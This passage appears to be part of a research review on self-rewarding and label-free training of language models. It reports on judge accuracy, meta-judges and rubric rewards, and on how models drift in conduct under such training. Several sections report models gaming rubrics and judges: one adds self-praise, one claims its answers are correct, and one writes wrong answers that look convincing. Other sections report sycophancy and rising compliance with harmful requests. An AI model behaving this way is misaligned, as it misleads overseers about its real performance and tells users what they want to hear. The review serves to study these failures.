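Gains from self-rewarding with a judging prompt have also levelled off or reversed. Three papers ran this method for three or four rounds as a baseline for a proposed improvement: *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the baselines' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The set-ups differ, so only the trend within each row is informative.

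| Model and paper | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Mistral 7B, Zhou and colleagues | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% | – |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Zhou and colleagues | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% | – |

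The Llama models kept improving, though unevenly, while the Mistral models peaked after one round. Without the correction for length, Mistral 7B Instruct appeared to improve in every round, from 16.1% to 28.4%, as its average response grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters.

One likely reason for such differences is the judge's initial accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used self-rewarding to train Llama 3.1 8B to respond safely. They measured how often the model's verdicts on its own responses agreed with GPT-5's, then lowered the model's accuracy as a judge by reversing some of its correct verdicts at random.

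| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in response quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no verdicts reversed) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

A drop of about 13 points in the judge's accuracy turned a gain into a substantial loss. The team repeated the runs with a frozen judge to measure how much of the loss came from the bad labels themselves. The first update was the same with either judge. With agreement at 72.1%, response quality then fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the policy, but by only 0.1 points when it was frozen. With agreement at 17.0%, it fell by another 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 points with the frozen one.

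Reward models tolerate a lot of random label error, and the frozen judge's results are consistent with that. In self-rewarding, such errors also damage the judge, because each update changes both how the model writes and how it judges. The accuracy at which gains turn into losses varies with the model and the task. Llama 3.2 3B's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 71.8% of the time, and its response quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% over three rounds even with no verdicts reversed.

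### Training the judge as well

In the original self-rewarding loop, the preference pairs contain responses but no judgments, so nothing trains the model to judge better after the seed data. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests that this is why gains level off, and adds a third role for the model, the *meta-judge*. The model writes 11 judgments of each response. For each prompt, the method selects the response whose scores vary most, and the meta-judge compares the judgments of that response two at a time. The best and worst judgments form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs along with the usual pairs of responses. To keep responses from growing longer, the method picks the shortest of the high-scoring responses as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser.

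After four rounds, the length-corrected win rate was 39.4% with the meta-judge and 35.5% for self-rewarding with similar length control. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct had scored 22.9%, so most of the gain did not depend on the meta-judge. The timing also complicates the explanation, because only the first two rounds trained the judge, but the lead was just 0.6 points after the third round and about 4 points after the fourth.

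Agreement with GPT-4 measures the judge more directly. On pairs that each model had picked as its own best and worst, the meta-rewarded model agreed with GPT-4 61.6% of the time after two rounds, compared with 54.9% for the baseline. By the fourth round, both were at about 64.5%. On pairs that GPT-4 had picked, the meta-rewarded model stayed about 4 points ahead.

The meta-judge soon developed faults too. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time a round later. This taught the judge to give higher scores. Its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first. Nothing outside the model corrected the meta-judge, so adding it moved the problem up a level.

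### Keeping good and bad responses apart

As a self-rewarding model improves, its worst responses improve too, so the preferred and rejected responses in each pair become more alike. DPO trains the model towards one and away from the other, and these two effects almost cancel when the responses are nearly identical. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from successive rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, and the gap in score between preferred and rejected responses shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the two also became more similar.

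Their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, takes the two responses in a pair from different versions of the model. The current model scores its own responses and those of the starting model, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes another set of responses. If one of these scores higher than the current model's best response, it replaces it as the preferred response, and the current model is trained again on the updated pairs.

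Two rounds of this method take about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% for self-rewarding. Corrected for length, the win rates were 27.94% and 19.92%. Most of the improvement came from the old rejected responses. Using those alone for four rounds gave a win rate of 29.06%, or 25.73% corrected for length.

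The benefit was much smaller for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 33.66% against 32.91%, or 38.70% against 35.57% after the correction. Better contrast also does not make the verdicts more accurate. Both methods improved when an outside judge with 13 billion parameters replaced the 8B model's own verdicts. A shrinking gradient explains a plateau but not a decline, because a model that receives almost no training signal stops changing. The declines in the Mistral runs therefore need another explanation, such as inaccurate verdicts.

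### Making the model's own signals agree

A model in a self-rewarding loop contains two judges, the prompted judge and DPO's implicit reward. Zhou and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B the two disagreed about which response was better in roughly half of pairs, and three rounds of training barely changed that.

Two judges whose verdicts were unrelated would disagree about as often. The prompted judge was probably the weaker of the two. On RewardBench pairs for which it gave a clear verdict, it was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the Mistral 7B Instruct version was right about 60% of the time. Self-rewarding with the implicit reward also worked better for Mistral 7B. After correcting for length, its final win rate was 14.2%, compared with 10.7% for the prompted judge.

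Their remedy trains the two signals to agree. Both estimate the probability that one response beats the other. The prompted judge compares the responses directly, and the method averages its verdicts over two prompts and both orders of the responses. When one signal is at least 70% confident, an extra loss pulls the other's estimate towards its own. DPO then uses only the pairs where both favour the same response.

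After three rounds, Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%. Training with Skywork, a strong outside reward model, reached 15.9%. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the third round with one part of the method removed at a time. The win rate was 22.7% without the extra loss and 22.4% without the DPO training on selected pairs. Since the second round had ended at 18.5%, both versions kept more than half of the third round's gain. The extra loss can improve the policy by itself, because adjusting the implicit reward also changes the policy's probabilities. Part of the method's overall lead may come from a difference in scoring, since the plain baseline scored one response at a time with a single prompt.

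In their tests on RewardBench, verdicts were correct more often when both signals picked the same winner than when either signal was used alone. But both signals come from the same weights and can share a mistake. If the prompted judge and the implicit reward both favour the email with the invented illness, the method treats that pair as reliable and trains on it.

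## Does a model trained on its own verdicts become more convincing or more correct?

A policy that trains on its own verdicts earns a reward for any answer it accepts, including wrong ones that look right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measures how much this matters on school mathematics, where a researcher can withhold the correct answers from the model and use them to check its progress.

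### An audit with hidden answers

Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters answered problems from GSM8K. In each iteration, each model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for correctness without an answer key, and answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as accepted. An accepted and a rejected answer to the same problem formed a preference pair for DPO.

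Zhou checked answers to 1,319 test problems against the answer key, which never appeared in a prompt or affected training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The accuracy was this low because Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and requiring a final answer and a trace of its work in a fixed format. This left plenty of wrong answers that the judge could accept.

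A control run used the answer key instead of the judge to choose the preference pairs. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

### Where the gap comes from

Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

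pass rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Before training, the judge accepted 0.964 of the right answers and 0.651 of the wrong ones, which gives

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

Subtracting the accuracy from the pass rate gives the amount by which the judge overstates it:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

The gap was 0.507 (0.515 − 0.008) before any training, so the judge was already badly wrong. Training widened the gap by about 0.23, to 0.735.

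The pass rate f cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. This bound is mostly arithmetic, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It could fail only because Zhou uses the accuracy from before training, which might fall later. The bound is still useful because it shows that a judge can overstate a policy's accuracy by at most the policy's error rate.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Gap after training | Bound on the gap |
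|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.906 | 0.735 | 0.791 |
| 8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.930 | 0.620 | 0.680 |
| 4B, mathematics, normal reasoning | 0.836 | 0.540 | 0.086 | 0.164 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | Not reported | −0.041 | 0.107 |

With normal reasoning, the gap was less than an eighth as large. The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but there were few of them.

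### Did the answers change, or only the judge?

Training made the models' wrong answers more convincing. Zhou had the judge from before training score wrong answers from both before and after, so that a more lenient judge could not explain a rise in the pass rate. On a sample of 128 test problems, this judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the 4B model gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterwards. For the 8B model, the share rose from 44% to 93%.

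The wrong answers that the judge accepted were clearly structured but contained arithmetic errors. A tidy solution might, for example, subtract 4 from 36 and get 34. Greater length does not explain why the judge accepted these answers, since they became shorter on average.

### Other judges made the same mistakes

Zhou then gave the 4B model's answers to judges that had not been used in its training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

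| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the policy) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel's figure of 55% is the lowest of the three runs, which averaged 65%. Three judges with these error rates would unanimously accept 47% of the wrong answers if their mistakes were independent (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Most of the panel's failure therefore came from each judge's own errors, and shared mistakes made it somewhat worse. Shared mistakes mattered more before training, when independent judges would have unanimously accepted 24% of the wrong answers and the panel accepted 44%.

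Zhou argues that the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks. If so, making wrong answers more plausible leads every judge to accept more of them, and no way of counting the votes can undo that. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

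This also weakens the common safeguard of checking progress with a judge from another developer. The acceptance rates imply that Llama would have accepted about 54% of all the answers before training and 58% afterwards, while Gemma's rate would have risen from 81% to 93%. Both judges' scores would have shown an improvement, although accuracy had not risen.

### Answering before judging

Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself and to reject an answer when uncertain. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and counted an acceptance only if the two answers matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, or roughly one of the about 90 wrong answers in the sample. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

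A judge that solves problems independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. This judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. Its actual rate was 71.9%, about ten times the limit, so it cannot have been solving the problems independently, regardless of its instructions. Hiding the policy's answer completely worked about as well as having the judge commit to its own answer first. On the full test set, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

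The experiment's setup favours this remedy in one respect. The judge and the policy were the same model, but the policy's reasoning was suppressed, and it solved about 21% of the problems compared with the judge's 93%. If the policy could reason as freely as the judge, it would make fewer mistakes, but the judge would probably make a larger share of the same ones.

When Zhou used the judge's hidden solution as the training reward, the reward accepted none of the policy's wrong answers in three runs. This prevented false gains, but accuracy did not improve, perhaps partly because the training was short. The reward also works much like a voting reward and has the same limits.

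The judge must also be able to solve the task. In a programming test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the one it rated best. When an 8B judge first committed to its own solution, the gap between its verdicts and unit test results fell from 0.378 to 0.227. The same step raised the 1.7B judge's gap from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of its solutions were wrong.

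Matching also requires answers that a program can compare. Two good emails to the professor will rarely have the same wording, so a judge that wrote its own email first couldn't evaluate another by checking whether the two matched.

### Does the same happen when the policy reasons normally?

In the programming test, the policy reasoned normally but got only about 30% of its programs right. The judge overstated the policy's accuracy by 0.275 when it scored one program per problem. A hard task can therefore produce a large gap even when reasoning isn't suppressed. But Zhou did not train a policy on the programming problems.

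The inflation does not always occur, either. Zhou repeated the mathematics training with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no gain in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a case in which a judge without an answer key made a policy more accurate. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote out its reasoning, on 5,584 mathematics problems. A separate judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model by their company, estimated the probability that each final answer was correct. They adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that about 80% of answers given a probability of 0.8 would be correct.

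| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Judge without an answer key | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Throughout training, the average reward stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy was not learning to fool the judge. Several differences from Zhou's experiment could explain this. The judge was much larger than the policy, it stayed frozen, and the labelled answers tied its scores to correctness. The policy also answered most test problems correctly from the start.

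The last difference seems to matter. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved, to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key. That gap is within the noise, but the judge's overconfidence on hard problems is consistent with Zhou's account.

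### Checking the problems instead of the answers

An outside check can also act on the problems that a model trains on. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied self-play in which one model has two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input. As solver, it predicts what the program will print. The team varied two things:

- **The filter.** When it was on, a program entered the training data only if it ran successfully and printed the same output twice.
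- **The solver's reward.** It came either from the program's real output or from agreement, meaning the share of the solver's 16 answers that were the same.

They repeated the experiment with a small artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one result. The table gives the solver's accuracy after training, with ranges covering two versions of the proposer's reward.

| Filter and solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
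|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Filter on, real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Filter on, agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Filter off, real output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Filter off, agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

Without the filter, the proposer wrote Python programs whose output depended on chance, for example on the order in which Python prints a set. These programs have no single correct answer, so the solver learned nothing useful even when its reward was based on the real output. The artificial language doesn't allow such programs, and the solver's accuracy in it stayed near the starting level when the reward came from real results. With the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right.

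Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than grounding the reward. But the filter is also an outside check, because it runs the code to ensure that each problem has an answer, even though it doesn't give that answer to the solver. A clean set of problems is also not always enough. He and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with definite answers, but accuracy still eventually fell under a voting reward, which also depends on agreement.

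The filter also had to be strict. When it let through 5% of the bad programs, the gap between the agreement reward and the solver's true accuracy on the training data grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with 20% let through but fell to 0.004 with 40%, so a developer who watched only that measure would have had little warning of the drop.

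Even a simple outside check can reveal errors that a strong judge misses. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote invalid Python 67% of the time. A 72-billion-parameter judge accepted 61% of those invalid programs, all of which a syntax check would have rejected without running any code. The same model had produced almost no invalid code in an earlier run. The cause of the change is unknown and could be a fault in loading the model.

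### Self-judgment beside an outcome reward

Self-judgment can also play a minor part in training, while an outside result provides most of the reward. In *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model learns to act as an agent in simulated households and an online shop. It writes a strategy, carries it out, and then lists the steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped with the task. Each listed step loses 0.1 points. The environment gives up to 1 point for completing the task, and the model can influence that score only by succeeding.

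The model's verdicts on its own steps agreed with GPT-5.5's 72.6% of the time at the start and 90.1% after 50 training steps, although training didn't reward it for judging well. Part of the rise came from GPT-5.5 finding fault with fewer steps. The published error rates imply that it faulted about 62% of steps at the start but only 31% later, so a judge that never flagged a step as faulty would by then have agreed 69% of the time. Agreement still improved clearly after correcting for chance, with Cohen's kappa rising from about 0.43 to 0.78.

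The small weight mattered in the shop tasks. A 3-billion-parameter model succeeded in 64.6% of them without self-judgment, 73.4% with a penalty of 0.1 per step, and 61.8% with a penalty of 1, which is as large as the reward for the whole task. In the household tasks, all three settings scored between 87% and 89%.

Xue and colleagues did not train the agent on self-judgment alone, so their results do not show that the outcome reward improved its judging. That explanation is plausible, though, because an agent that learns which actions succeed should also get better at recognising useless ones.

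### Tasks with no hidden answer

Open-ended tasks have no answer key to hide from the model, so researchers usually use a more detailed standard or a stronger judge instead. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier prompts, with the model grading its own answers against each prompt's criteria. On the hardest 1,000 prompts, which it had not trained on, its score from GPT-4.1 rose from 0.147 to 0.500. When a frozen copy of the model did the grading during training, the score reached 0.446.

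This is strong evidence that self-judgment can help on open-ended tasks when experts supply the criteria. The model's agreement with physicians about which criteria an answer met did not decline during training. But GPT-4.1 also scored the answers against physicians' criteria, so its scores could not reflect harm that the criteria leave out. The answers became less concise and less clear.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a rubric can leave out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with a strong outside judge that applied a rubric to each answer. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

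The trained model's answers were more complete, but the judges rated them less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding claims, even false ones. Judges' usual preference for long answers cannot explain the result, because without the rubric they preferred the shorter ones.

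*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy during training with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a widening gap between their scores as a sign of reward hacking. A constant bias in either judge cannot widen the gap. However, the method does not detect errors that both judges miss, and Zhou's results show that such errors can become more common during training.

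Researchers can also plant a known fault in the judge and test whether the policy learns to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They used the score without the bonus to measure quality. In six of eight settings, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus, and its reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. After training on medical questions, the model scored 47.4 on HealthBench if the judge had no planted fault during training and 36.1 if the judge had rewarded self-praise.

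Judges can have this fault even when nobody planted it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found responses that earned credit on a rubric because they included a statement that they were correct. In the email to the professor, the equivalent would be a closing line telling the student that the reply is polite, honest and complete.

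## What does self-generated feedback do to a model's values?

Most questions of conduct have no answer key that a researcher can check a reply against, as many mathematics problems do. Suppose a student tells the model, "I'll say I was ill. It isn't true, but that's fine, isn't it?" One judge may prefer a reply that reassures the student, and another may prefer one that advises against lying. When the model is the judge, its existing leanings help determine which reply it chooses, even if developers have written a standard for it to apply.

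### One constitution, three judges

Written principles, as in Constitutional AI, have an advantage over stored labels because anyone can read them and developers can revise them without collecting new human judgements. But the model judging the responses can still interpret a principle such as avoiding harm in many ways.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three open models rank responses according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave, with the full text in the prompt. They then estimated how much each kind of behaviour raised or lowered a response's rank. Sycophancy, which means bending a judgement towards what the user wants to hear, raised a response's rank with Gemma 3 12B, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. It had almost no effect with Qwen3 14B and lowered the rank with GPT-OSS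 20B. Each model also did its own scoring of how sycophantic the responses were, so scoring errors may explain some of the difference.

Without written principles, the model's existing behaviour has even more influence. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models with TTRL's voting reward on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful requests. Training usually strengthened whichever behaviour was already dominant, refusal or compliance. Refusals had an advantage because they tend to end in the same words. TTRL counts these as the same answer, so refusals can win a vote even when most responses comply. Training on mathematics alone changed little.

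### Training models with known faults

It is hard to tell whether training has made a model's conduct worse if nobody knows what its conduct was like before. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, therefore started with models they had made faulty on purpose. At the UK AI Security Institute, they fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults:

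- **Reward hacking:** gaming a task, for example by writing a program that works only on the known test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow fine-tuning, in this case on risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The fine-tuning examples contained only correct answers, but the models learned to confirm wrong ones too.

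They then trained the faulty models further with seven methods that need no human labels. In five, the model wrote responses to new prompts and learned from them through supervised fine-tuning. One of these kept the response the model was most confident in, for example, and another had the model revise a draft. Two of the five also used a separate model to rank or compare responses, so not all the feedback was self-generated. The other two of the seven methods trained the model to treat a prompt the same way with and without a misleading cue.

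The self-rewarding method in this study is much simpler than Yuan and colleagues' loop. The model wrote one response to each prompt, scored it from 0 to 5, and learned to reproduce the score followed by the response. The method used no preference pairs or DPO and ran for one round.

The table shows how often each fault became less common and how much its rate changed. "Plain self-training" is a control in which the model learned from one of its own responses per prompt, generated by always choosing the most likely token, with no scoring or selection. The average changes exclude the 70-billion-parameter models.

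| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell, all seven methods | Average change, five response-writing methods | Average change, plain self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −9.1 points | −7.1 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | −1.8 points | −0.8 points |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | −0.3 points | +1.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | +4.2 points | −0.7 points |

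Results varied so much between runs that the averages are a poor guide to any single model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed in its instruction-trained version. Reward hacking fell in most runs with smaller models but did not fall in any of the ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, where it rose by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more consistently, although they had only one run for each combination of model, method and fault at that size.

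The two methods that use misleading cues reduced reward hacking the most, by around 50 points. These reductions may partly reflect general damage to the models, which averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%.

Training can also fix one fault in a model while making it less safe in another way. After the label-free training, the average score on StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113. Scores rose in 489 of 494 runs.

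### When does picking the best response make a fault worse?

Africa and Mani derive a condition for methods that write several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. If the probability that a response is faulty never falls as its score rises, keeping the top response makes the fault at least as common as it was before selection, and choosing from more responses never weakens this effect. If that probability never rises with the score, selection makes the fault no more common.

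Suppose the model's replies to the student score 3, 4 or 5, each a third of the time, and 30% of all replies are sycophantic. The best of three replies scores 5 about 70% of the time, 4 about 26% and 3 about 4%. The effect of choosing the best reply on sycophancy depends on how sycophancy varies with the score.

| Sycophantic share among replies scoring 3, 4 and 5 | One reply | Best of 3 | Best of 100 |
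|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 30% | 37% | 40% |
| 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40%, 30%, 20% | 30% | 23% | 20% |

Selection alone cannot raise the rate of a behavior in the training data above its rate at the top score. In most of the curves that Africa and Mani measured, the rate varied by less than ten points between the lowest and highest scores, so selection could change it only slightly. Adding candidates didn't reliably help either. With the self-rewarding method, reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B fell most when the model wrote only one response per prompt and did not change when it chose from eight.

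Africa and Mani conclude that retraining on self-generated text, more than selection, caused most of the changes. The control supports this for reward hacking and emergent misalignment, which also fell with plain self-training. The reason is less clear. A model that learned from a large, fair sample of its own responses would stay the same on average. But these methods favour likely tokens, revise drafts or discard some answers, so their samples are not fair. This bias may strengthen behaviour that takes the same form every time. The sycophantic responses followed a set pattern of validation and praise, whereas the reward hacks varied widely.

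Sycophancy did not rise with plain self-training, so Africa and Mani attribute its increase under other methods partly to selection and scoring. The evidence for this is weaker, because in paired comparisons only one of the response-writing methods raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did. The self-rewarding method raised it by 6 points on average without choosing between responses, so selection cannot be the cause there. The cause might be the score in front of each response or the more random sampling.

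The condition may matter more in the original self-rewarding loop, which trains the model towards its highest-scoring response and away from its lowest-scoring one. If sycophantic replies score slightly higher, a small β can turn this into a large change in probability, and the next round starts from the changed model. Africa and Mani did not test this.

### Human preferences teach sycophancy too

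A fixed outside judge would not necessarily avoid the problem. When Africa and Mani used a Skywork reward model to pick the best response, sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, to the people who label responses. For a given prompt, the most important labels compare a reply that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user, because only these comparisons directly set the reward gap between the two kinds of reply.

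Suppose the student wrongly believes that the course has no penalty for late work, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees over one that corrects the student. The reward for agreeing is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, the best policy agrees 39% of the time when β is 1, but the same rater preference raises this to 96% when β is 0.1.

A reward model can encourage sycophancy even if it gives agreeing replies a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose one in ten agreeing replies is so rude that it loses 99% of its comparisons with a correction, while the other nine win 60% of theirs. The rude reply's reward is 4.6 below the correction's, so the average reward for agreeing replies is 0.09 below the correction's. With β at 0.1, the best policy still agrees about 96% of the time, because it drops the rude reply and keeps the others.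 The average reward gap reliably predicts the direction of change only when training changes the policy very slightly.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for such gaps in public reward models, which Fein and colleagues had also found to favour users' wrong answers. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the best response from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

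Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. They prove which penalty stops sycophancy from rising while changing the RLHF policy as little as possible. In the first example, that penalty is 0.41, which cancels the raters' preference and keeps agreement at 30%. They did not test the correction on a trained model. To use it, developers would need to detect both that the user's belief is false and that the reply endorses it, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

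The reason raters favour agreement is also uncertain. They may want to be supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, labels should be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, but Shapira and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on other models. However, Gemma's rankings show that a model can favour sycophancy even when the prompt includes a rule against it.

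### Splitting a constitution into criteria

Gaebler and colleagues could see what Gemma's rankings favoured because their reward adds up separate scores. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the constitution into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates certainty or gives needlessly harsh feedback. Their experiments used 89 of these, mostly ones on which the responses differed.

The model they were training scored each response on every criterion and separately ranked the responses under the whole constitution. The team then found the weights that best predicted the rankings:

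reward(y) = Σ weight × score of y on the criterion

The grader scores sycophancy by removing the user's opinion from the prompt, getting a new reply, and checking whether the model's assessment changed. Praise does not count as sycophancy if the model also gives it without seeing the user's opinion.

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and sycophancy a weight of +0.3. A reply that scores 2 for accuracy and 3 for sycophancy gets a total of 2.9, which beats a reply that scores 2.5 for accuracy and 0 for sycophancy. If developers set the sycophancy weight to zero, the second reply scores higher, 2.5 to 2. They can make this change without collecting new preferences or rewriting the constitution.

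The team tried two ways of correcting the weights. One adds a penalty for sycophancy to the fitted reward. The other constrains the fit so that desirable behaviour cannot have a negative weight and undesirable behaviour cannot have a positive one. This constraint prevents the reward from giving a bonus for sycophancy, but it can still leave sycophancy unpenalised by setting its weight to zero.

For each reward, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt from a fixed set. They then asked the model to rate a piece of writing on a five-point scale, once after the user praised the writing and once after the user criticised it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference also shrank for arguments, although the models had trained only on feedback about poems and mathematical solutions.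 Some difference remained even with the largest penalty. Adding the penalties to the constrained reward gave similar results.

Changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments also moved the models in either political direction, including on topics left out of training. Increasing the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful with harmful requests as well. Separate weights make these choices visible, but someone still has to set the weights.

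The criteria may also block biases that nobody has identified. The team had models recommend one of two jobs to a person, and altered the preference labels to favour gender stereotypes. The criteria record whether gender affected a recommendation, but not which gender benefited, so the reward cannot directly favour stereotypes. As the labels became more biased, models trained with this reward changed little, while models trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped recommendations. The comparison was uneven, because the ordinary reward models were fine-tuned on 400 job preferences, any of which could be altered. The criteria-based reward was fitted to only 200 of these, along with unaltered rankings from the other experiments, which would have diluted the bias.

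These experiments also barely tested whether the reward can be exploited, because the models learned from a fixed set of responses and could not search for new ways to score well. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy trained with reinforcement learning can exploit what a rubric leaves out, and a list of 89 criteria will also leave some things out.

### Safety tests of self-trained models

Few published studies evaluate the safety of the full self-rewarding loop, in which a model is repeatedly trained with DPO on its own verdicts. In the closest study, Zhu and colleagues found that one model's responses became slightly safer, while those of a smaller model that was a poorer judge became much less safe. They did not measure whether the models became more sycophantic or changed in other ways.

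Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had trained on tasks they wrote themselves, including models that invent coding problems and solve them. Safety scores fell in every model, and when the team repeated the coding method on two models for 200 steps, safety tended to decline during training. The models did not judge their own conduct, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of self-judging. Further training on ordinary tasks can also weaken a model's earlier safety training.

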